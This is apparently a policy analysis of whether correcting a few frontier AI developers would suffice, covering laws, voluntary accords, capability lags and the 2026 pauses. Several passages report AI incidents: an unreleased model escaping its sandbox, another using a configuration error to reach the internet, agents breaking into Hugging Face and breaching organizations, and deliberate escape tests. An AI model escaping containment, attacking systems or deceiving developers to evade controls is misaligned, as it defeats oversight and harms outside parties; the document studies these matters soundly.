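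Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in late 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's requires large developers to register from the same day, but its audits start a year later.

The definitions may soon change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. A presidential order of September 29 gave the federal government 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence," according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If a federal law or regulation later defines frontier developers, California's department must align its recommendations with that definition where doing so suits the state law's purposes.

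### Who has signed

**The EU Code of Practice** is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI (now SpaceXAI) had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers were absent. They still have to obey the Act if it covers their models, but must prove their compliance another way. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies are at the frontier, because the safety chapter matters only to the few with the most advanced models.

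**The Seoul commitments** date from an international summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Z.ai, which was then called Zhipu AI. Nvidia and MiniMax joined later. Of the three voluntary agreements, only this one has Chinese signatories.

Executives from six companies signed the **White House Accord** alongside President Trump. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, welcomed commitments from the leaders of "every major American lab". His description is roughly right for companies near the lead, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign,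 while Nvidia did, although its best model was 17 months behind.

In a separate agreement in May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI promised to let CAISI, the US government's evaluator, assess early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A broader voluntary framework followed an August meeting between the White House and the major AI companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the attendees. The table below omits this framework because its rules are unpublished and outsiders can't check exactly whom they cover.

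### Coverage by developer

The three state laws share a column because their compute and revenue tests are the same. In that column, "covered" means the company is probably a large frontier developer, even though the duties under New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet begun. For the voluntary agreements, it means the company has signed.

| Developer | EU AI Act, systemic risk | EU Code, safety chapter | California, New York and Illinois | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
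|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Google DeepMind | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SpaceXAI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Meta | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Microsoft | Covered | Covered | Uncertain | Covered | Not covered |
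| Amazon | Uncertain | Covered | Uncertain | Covered | Not covered |
| Nvidia | Covered | Not covered | Uncertain | Covered | Covered |
| Mistral | Covered | Covered | Uncertain | Covered | Not covered |
| Moonshot | Uncertain | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered | Not covered |
| Alibaba | Uncertain | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek | Uncertain | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
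| Z.ai | Uncertain | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| MiniMax | Uncertain | Not covered | Uncertain | Covered | Not covered |
| ByteDance | Uncertain | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered | Not covered |

Most of the uncertain entries are uncertain because the developers haven't disclosed their training compute. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Alibaba and ByteDance easily pass the revenue test, but no published estimate puts any of their models above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The state laws probably don't cover Mistral, since the largest estimate for its models is about a fifth of the threshold. The "covered" entries for Google, Meta and Anthropic are also inferred, because these companies have more than enough chips for a training run above the threshold but no current published estimate puts any of their models there.

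Some of these entries should become clearer in 2027. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), and Illinois plans to do the same. These lists will provide official counts, but they will omit any company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold.

### How developers fall outside

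**Efficient models.** Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 3% below the European threshold. If that estimate is slightly too low, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The estimate is less than a tenth of the American threshold, although the model was less than seven months behind the leaders in September. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk even if it is below the European threshold, but the state laws give officials no such power.

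New York's original law partly closed this gap. According to JD Supra, it also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. At an assumed $2.50 per H100-hour, a run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs about $17 million, so a distilled model of that size would have qualified. Its developer would still have been exempt if it had spent less than $100 million in total on frontier models. The amended law has no clause on distillation.

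The California and New York laws probably also don't cover someone who improves a downloaded model. Both states count the compute from the original training run towards a model's total, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model can itself be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the amount of compute that defines a frontier model. A company that downloads such a model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards is therefore not a frontier developer.

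**Companies with little revenue.** At the same assumed price, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $174 million, which a start-up could pay with investors' money before it had sold anything. It would be a frontier developer under all three laws but not a large one, so it would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. Even if its sales passed $500 million in February, it would not become a large developer until the following January.

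Z.ai also falls below the revenue threshold, with 2025 revenue of $105 million. A state-backed developer could stay below it too if it relied on grants or government investment. New York and Illinois also define a "person" in terms of nongovernmental bodies, which seems to exclude government laboratories, and New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

The case for exempting small companies is that they have fewer staff to write reports, and lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening firms behind the frontier. But California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models from such firms "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that it might then need to legislate again. It was therefore treating the few large developers as a place to start, which is a weaker position than claiming that covering them is enough.

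**Territory.** New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they trained it. ByteDance has trained a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but if it offers that model only in China, the Act doesn't apply. This limit makes sense for consumer protection but works less well for cyberattacks, because people can use a model offered only in China to attack targets in other countries.

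All three state laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for copying, so a covered developer that publishes weights must also publish a transparency report. The laws don't require it to recover the copies, which it couldn't do anyway. People who only run a copy are not frontier developers, because they haven't trained anything.

A voluntary agreement commits only the developers that sign it, and the list of signatories can go out of date quickly. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute signed in Seoul but have since fallen far behind. Two years after Seoul, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which never signed, were both within nine months of the lead.

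### What the instruments can make a developer do

A company can be on a list without anyone having the power to make it change its plans. California's law is mainly about disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. The law doesn't require an official to approve a model before its release or give anyone the power to halt a training run.

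The law can still affect development through the company's own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model with some dangerous capability, and the company releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue. This makes the framework stronger than a voluntary promise. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

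The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity or the loss of a government contract would probably worry such a company more.

New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement registers developers rather than licensing them, because they must provide names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

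Illinois adds the strongest check of the three states. It will require independent yearly audits, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the bill, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. The auditor judges whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

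Similar audits may spread. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license the auditors. It also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. A New York State Senate bill would also introduce outside verifiers.

Incident reports can alert a government in time to act, but the duty to file them is narrow. California allows 15 days for most reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the incidents that all three laws define involve death, injury or damage above $1 billion. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm was probably far below that level. Under definitions like these, a developer would have to report such an attack only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls.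 The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House Accord goes beyond disclosure to cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and after release, to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check the controls, and to make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. A company that took these promises seriously might well change or stop a training run. But the Accord is not a law, sets no common testing method and appoints no official auditor, according to Business Standard. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to write the steps into law as the technology develops.

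The Seoul commitments contain the clearest written promise to stop. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. The sufficiency claim needs this kind of correction. Nine of the 15 developers in the table were on the original list of signatories, and two more joined later. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and none faces a penalty for breaking the promise.

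Only the AI Act lets a public authority take a model away from customers. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. A fine that size is enough to make a company redesign a model it wants to sell in Europe, but a company willing to give up the European market could keep training the same model and selling it elsewhere.

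## Testing whether correcting a handful would be enough

Even if a perfect law made the five leading American developers stop just short of some dangerous capability, Moonshot and Alibaba would be only about six months behind. Correcting the five would still be enough if people could prepare in six months, or if the leaders used the time to find something that made the followers' models safer too. More generally, the sufficiency claim holds only if:

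- the corrected group includes everyone who can reach the dangerous level within the period that matters;
- the group stays ahead of everyone else;
- its models and methods don't leak to developers outside it.

Whether the lags are long enough depends on how much time people need to make the capability safe or to build defences against it. Nobody knows how much that is. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. That is only his judgement, but it gives a figure to compare the lags with.

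A developer that holds back alone may not stay ahead. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. According to the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this.

Leaks are also a serious possibility. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That is a reassuring sign of effort, but it raises doubts about how secure the company was before. If a thief copied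 the weights of a dangerous model, the leaders' restraint would no longer gain any time.

### The published case for and against

Belfield also makes one of the strongest published cases for focusing on a few developers. If better models keep requiring more compute, as he assumes, a training run by 2030 could use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP and tens of millions of H100 equivalents, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. No university, open-source group or start-up could raise that much, so governments could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He adds that the compute supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear material supply chain. Many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between six and 59.

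But Belfield also proposes an international agency to monitor AI regulation, and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries the agency has not certified. In his plan, correcting those few companies is enough because the chip controls keep everyone else from catching up. He concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, algorithms improved a lot, or developers learned to train large models across scattered data centers.

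Two years later, the evidence is mixed. Competing for the lead does cost billions of dollars, as Belfield expected. But in September DeepSeek V4 Pro was less than seven months behind the leading model, and it was trained with about a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at which he expected scrutiny to begin.

The strongest case against the idea that correcting a handful would be enough rests on Barnett's estimates of falling training costs. As training gets cheaper, more organizations can reach a given capability, so a correction limited to today's leaders would eventually miss most of them. It seems that a few organizations will reach a new capability first, as Belfield argues, and that many more will reach it later, as Barnett argues. Whether correcting those few would be enough therefore depends on how soon the others follow.

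Even Amodei, whose proposals focus on the leading companies, doesn't claim that correcting some of them is enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". According to Diario TI, he argues that a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, so safety rules should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. He would still apply them only to frontier companies, so it is important to update the list of those companies as others catch up.

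### Restraint and safety that spreads

Stopping or slowing down protects people only until an uncorrected developer reaches the dangerous level. A safety method or defence can keep protecting them after that, because people outside the corrected group can use it too.

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic relies on this. He expects other companies to adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, and he tries to spread good practices through recruitment. When someone joins because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but at least one practice did spread quickly. When Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI said it would do the same.

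In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's approach also spreads the race. Anthropic tries to stay near the front partly to influence others, but its progress pushes them to build more powerful AI. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says a company can set an example without leading, though less effectively. That concession weakens the argument for trying to stay in first place.

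A published safety method helps only if the next developer wants it and can afford it. It could prevent an accident at a careless company, but it won't stop someone who downloads a model to remove its safeguards. A defence protects potential victims in both cases, as long as they install it.

OpenAI's work during its autumn pause is a small example. The company told agents to try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then disclosed flaws to the software's maintainers. Anyone who installs the resulting fixes is safer from every model that might exploit those flaws, including models from developers that never paused.

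Restraint and spreading safety methods therefore work best together. If the leaders stop, they need time to find a safety method or defence, and others then need time to adopt it. Correcting the leaders is enough if the two steps together take less time than the first uncorrected developer needs to catch up.

### How much time restraint buys

Let *T* be the date on which the leader would reach the dangerous level, and *L* the lag of the first uncorrected developer. If everyone in the corrected group stops just before *T*, the uncorrected developer reaches that level at *T* + *L*, so the group's restraint delays the danger by *L*.

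Slowing down buys at most the same amount. Suppose the leaders are *d* months from the dangerous level at their normal pace, and they slow to a fraction *s* of it. They would now take *d*/*s* months, while the follower would take *d* + *L*. The time bought depends on whoever gets there first:

$$\text{time bought} = \min\left(\frac{d}{s} - d,\ L\right)$$

If the danger is 12 months away and the leaders slow to half their pace, they would reach it after 24 months. A follower six months behind would reach it after 18, so the slowdown would delay the danger by six months. If the leaders slow only to 90% of their pace, they would reach it first, after 13.3 months, and the delay would be about six weeks.

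The table below uses the lags measured on September 1, 2026. The last two columns show what happens if the follower covers the remaining distance at half its normal pace or a quarter faster.

| Corrected group | First uncorrected developer | Months bought | At half pace | A quarter faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Moonshot, Alibaba or SpaceXAI | 5.9 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
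| Those three plus SpaceXAI and Meta | Moonshot or Alibaba | 5.9 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| All eight developers within nine months of the lead | Z.ai or Thinking Machines | 9.4 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| All American and Chinese developers | Mistral | 17.1 | 34.2 | 13.7 |

Adding SpaceXAI and Meta to the first three adds almost no time, because Moonshot and Alibaba are as close behind as SpaceXAI. The measured lags are uncertain, so having one fewer competitor might delay the first arrival by a week or two. Including China adds much more time. If people need Amodei's "year or two", only the last row reaches it at the follower's normal pace. The first two rows come close only if the followers slow to half speed.

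Followers might slow down because they train on the leaders' outputs and learn from the leaders which research directions work. They might also find it easier to catch up than to lead. Thezvi thinks the American advantage over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in how far Chinese developers would push the frontier on their own. But researchers who want to keep working on the most powerful models could leave a company that had stopped, and customers could move their spending to its competitors, which would speed up the followers. The figures of half pace and a quarter faster are illustrations, since nobody has measured either effect.

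The 17 months in the last row are also uncertain, because the benchmark data may not include every capable developer outside the United States and China. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, who estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bellamy is judging his own organization's model, but if he is right, correcting every American and Chinese developer would gain only about six months.

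Open-weight models create a similar problem. Kimi K3's weights are already public, so a company in any country can start from a model 5.9 months behind the lead. It would then have to close the gap through post-training or by training a better base model. Seventeen months is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Including China would also require an agreement that both governments trust. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until Washington and Beijing can ensure that people keep control of them. Amodei argues that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that a violation would not threaten the other side's military survival. A limited agreement would be easier to reach, but it might not cover the capability people are worried about.

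### If the danger needs a lot of compute

In the model so far, a developer becomes dangerous as soon as its AI models are good enough. For a danger such as large-scale automated AI research, a follower would need the chips as well as the capability, so restraint would delay the danger until the follower had both.

Suppose the danger requires 1.5 million H100 equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stopped, the answer would barely change. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million by mid-2026 and would reach 1.5 million in less than four months if it tripled its compute every year, which is still shorter than its 5.9-month lag in capability.

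If all five American developers stopped, a Chinese developer would have to find the chips. Assume it starts with 200,000 H100 equivalents, a fifth of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025:

| Assumption about the Chinese developer | Months to get enough compute | Months bought |
|---|---|---|
| It triples its compute every year | 22 | 22 |
| It triples its compute, and better algorithms cut the amount needed fourfold a year | 10 | 10 |
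| Export controls limit its growth to 50% a year | 60 | 60 |
| It can use every chip that Chinese companies own, and triples that stock every year | 4 | 5.9 |

Correcting SpaceXAI and Meta adds almost nothing in the basic model, but here it could make a difference of years. The claim that correcting a handful would be enough is therefore much stronger for dangers that need a lot of compute, particularly if chip suppliers also refuse to sell to the followers. That advantage could disappear if the Chinese government combined the country's chips, as in the last row, because the time the leaders gained would again depend on how far Chinese developers lag in capability.

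Cyberattacks are at the other extreme. Someone with one server can run a capable open-weight model, so the leaders' compute advantage provides no extra time.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back in 2026, so the events of that summer and autumn are a partial test of restraint.

| Developer | What it held back | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | February to June | About four months |
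| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | From November to January | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cites early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios reported that the August pause was two weeks long. The September pause came after another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

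Anthropic says no incident caused its delay. It told investors in October that it had postponed pre-training to better protect the model's weights, and Amodei described the decision publicly on November 30. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows the original date and no outsider will see the run begin. Tech Trenches still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

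Other developers released models throughout these months. In the first half of August, Alibaba, Meta, SpaceXAI, Google and DeepSeek released new models, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported the call to slow down, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

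These releases don't show that anyone took advantage of the pauses. Developers had presumably finished most of the training before the pauses began, and a run that OpenAI delayed in September would affect its releases only later. The pauses were also too short for their effect to be measurable on benchmarks. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, 11 days of progress amount to 0.4 points and six weeks to 1.6, while the 90% interval for a leading model extends about three points either way.

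A few weeks is also too short to tell whether followers would slow down without the leaders, or whether researchers would leave. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and took back the ECI record, so it evidently kept its place at the front despite its two-week pause, but we can't infer much from that about a six-month pause.

The US and Chinese governments were more clearly opposed. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper China Daily compared the proposed cooperation to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. President Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. After Trump and Xi met later in September, the two countries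 agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not to a slowdown.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals and makes it harder for competitors to copy through distillation, but it doesn't make the model safe inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test, so delaying a release would not have stopped them.

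Anthropic's newest measure does restrict research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model to improve the capabilities of future models, though it may use it for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

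Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI starts to improve itself, the most dangerous capabilities might be six Claude generations away. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is within Amodei's "year or two". That longer total probably overstates the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. The full delay would also require that no follower reach those capabilities first.

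Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would be much stricter than a waiting period, but if it stopped only American developers, its result in the model would be 5.9 months, the same as for any other complete halt by them.

### Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders

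Smaller companies worry that a slowdown would protect the leaders from competition. Bellamy told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most compute, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller competitors might have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

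Except perhaps for Bedoya, these people have an interest in the outcome, but so do the leaders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei proposed the slowdown while Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The objection applies mainly to a freeze that binds everyone. If only the leaders slow down, followers can catch up and the leaders lose their advantage. But restraint by the leaders alone gains little time, and the broader freeze that would gain more also preserves their lead.

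Amodei's proposed law tries to avoid this by exempting smaller companies. It would also block models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match, instead of capping compute. A follower could then keep improving until it reached a threshold, so its gap with the leaders would shrink. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, is still suspicious of rules aimed only at frontier companies. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks those companies have enough lawyers to shape the rules in their favour and then keep others out. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would enforce the rules.

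On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies, largely through public statements on September 12, illegally agreed to slow down, and that the slowdown would make the subscriptions less valuable.

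Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs cite the open letter that employees of several AI companies signed in July. The plaintiffs object to an agreement among competitors, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

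Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, which asked the government to mediate safety discussions between companies, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Under either view, restraint is possible without a private agreement. A company can pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or a law could require everyone to wait.

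The court has not decided whether an illegal agreement existed. In November, a judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Until the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to avoid discussing a joint pause, even if they would eventually win.

In a second lawsuit, four non-profit groups made nearly the opposite request. In November, they asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the groups won everything, the court would correct the five developers in the second row of the table of time bought, and Moonshot and Alibaba would still be about six months behind.

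### Few developers can fail alike

Even if a handful of developers did everything they promised, they could all make the same mistake. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance in a given year that its main safety method fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one method fails is 41%, and the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same method and it works or fails for everyone at once, the chance that at least one fails drops to 10%, but the chance that all five fail rises to 10%.

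Whether it is safer for developers to share one safety method or use different ones depends on the danger. If one failure anywhere is catastrophic, five developers sharing a good method are safer than five using different methods of equal quality. If people can recover from one failure, different methods help because unaffected developers can show what went wrong. A safety method that spreads to every developer protects many more people when it works, but it also spreads any undiscovered flaw.

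The incidents of 2026 suggest that failures at different developers are related. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and a configuration error also let OpenAI's model reach the internet in September. Amodei says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. OpenAI's agents also found flaws in open-source software, and any other developer that uses the same software to contain its models would have the same weakness.

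An outside evaluator can spread a mistake too. If one organization designs the tests for several developers, an error in its setup could let all their models reach real targets, and a danger it didn't think to test for could go unnoticed at all of them. Embedded evaluators would see more than a single test, but thezvi reports that developers are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Using several evaluators with different methods would make them less likely to all miss the same danger, but it would also give more people access to the models and methods that the leaders are trying to keep from leaking.
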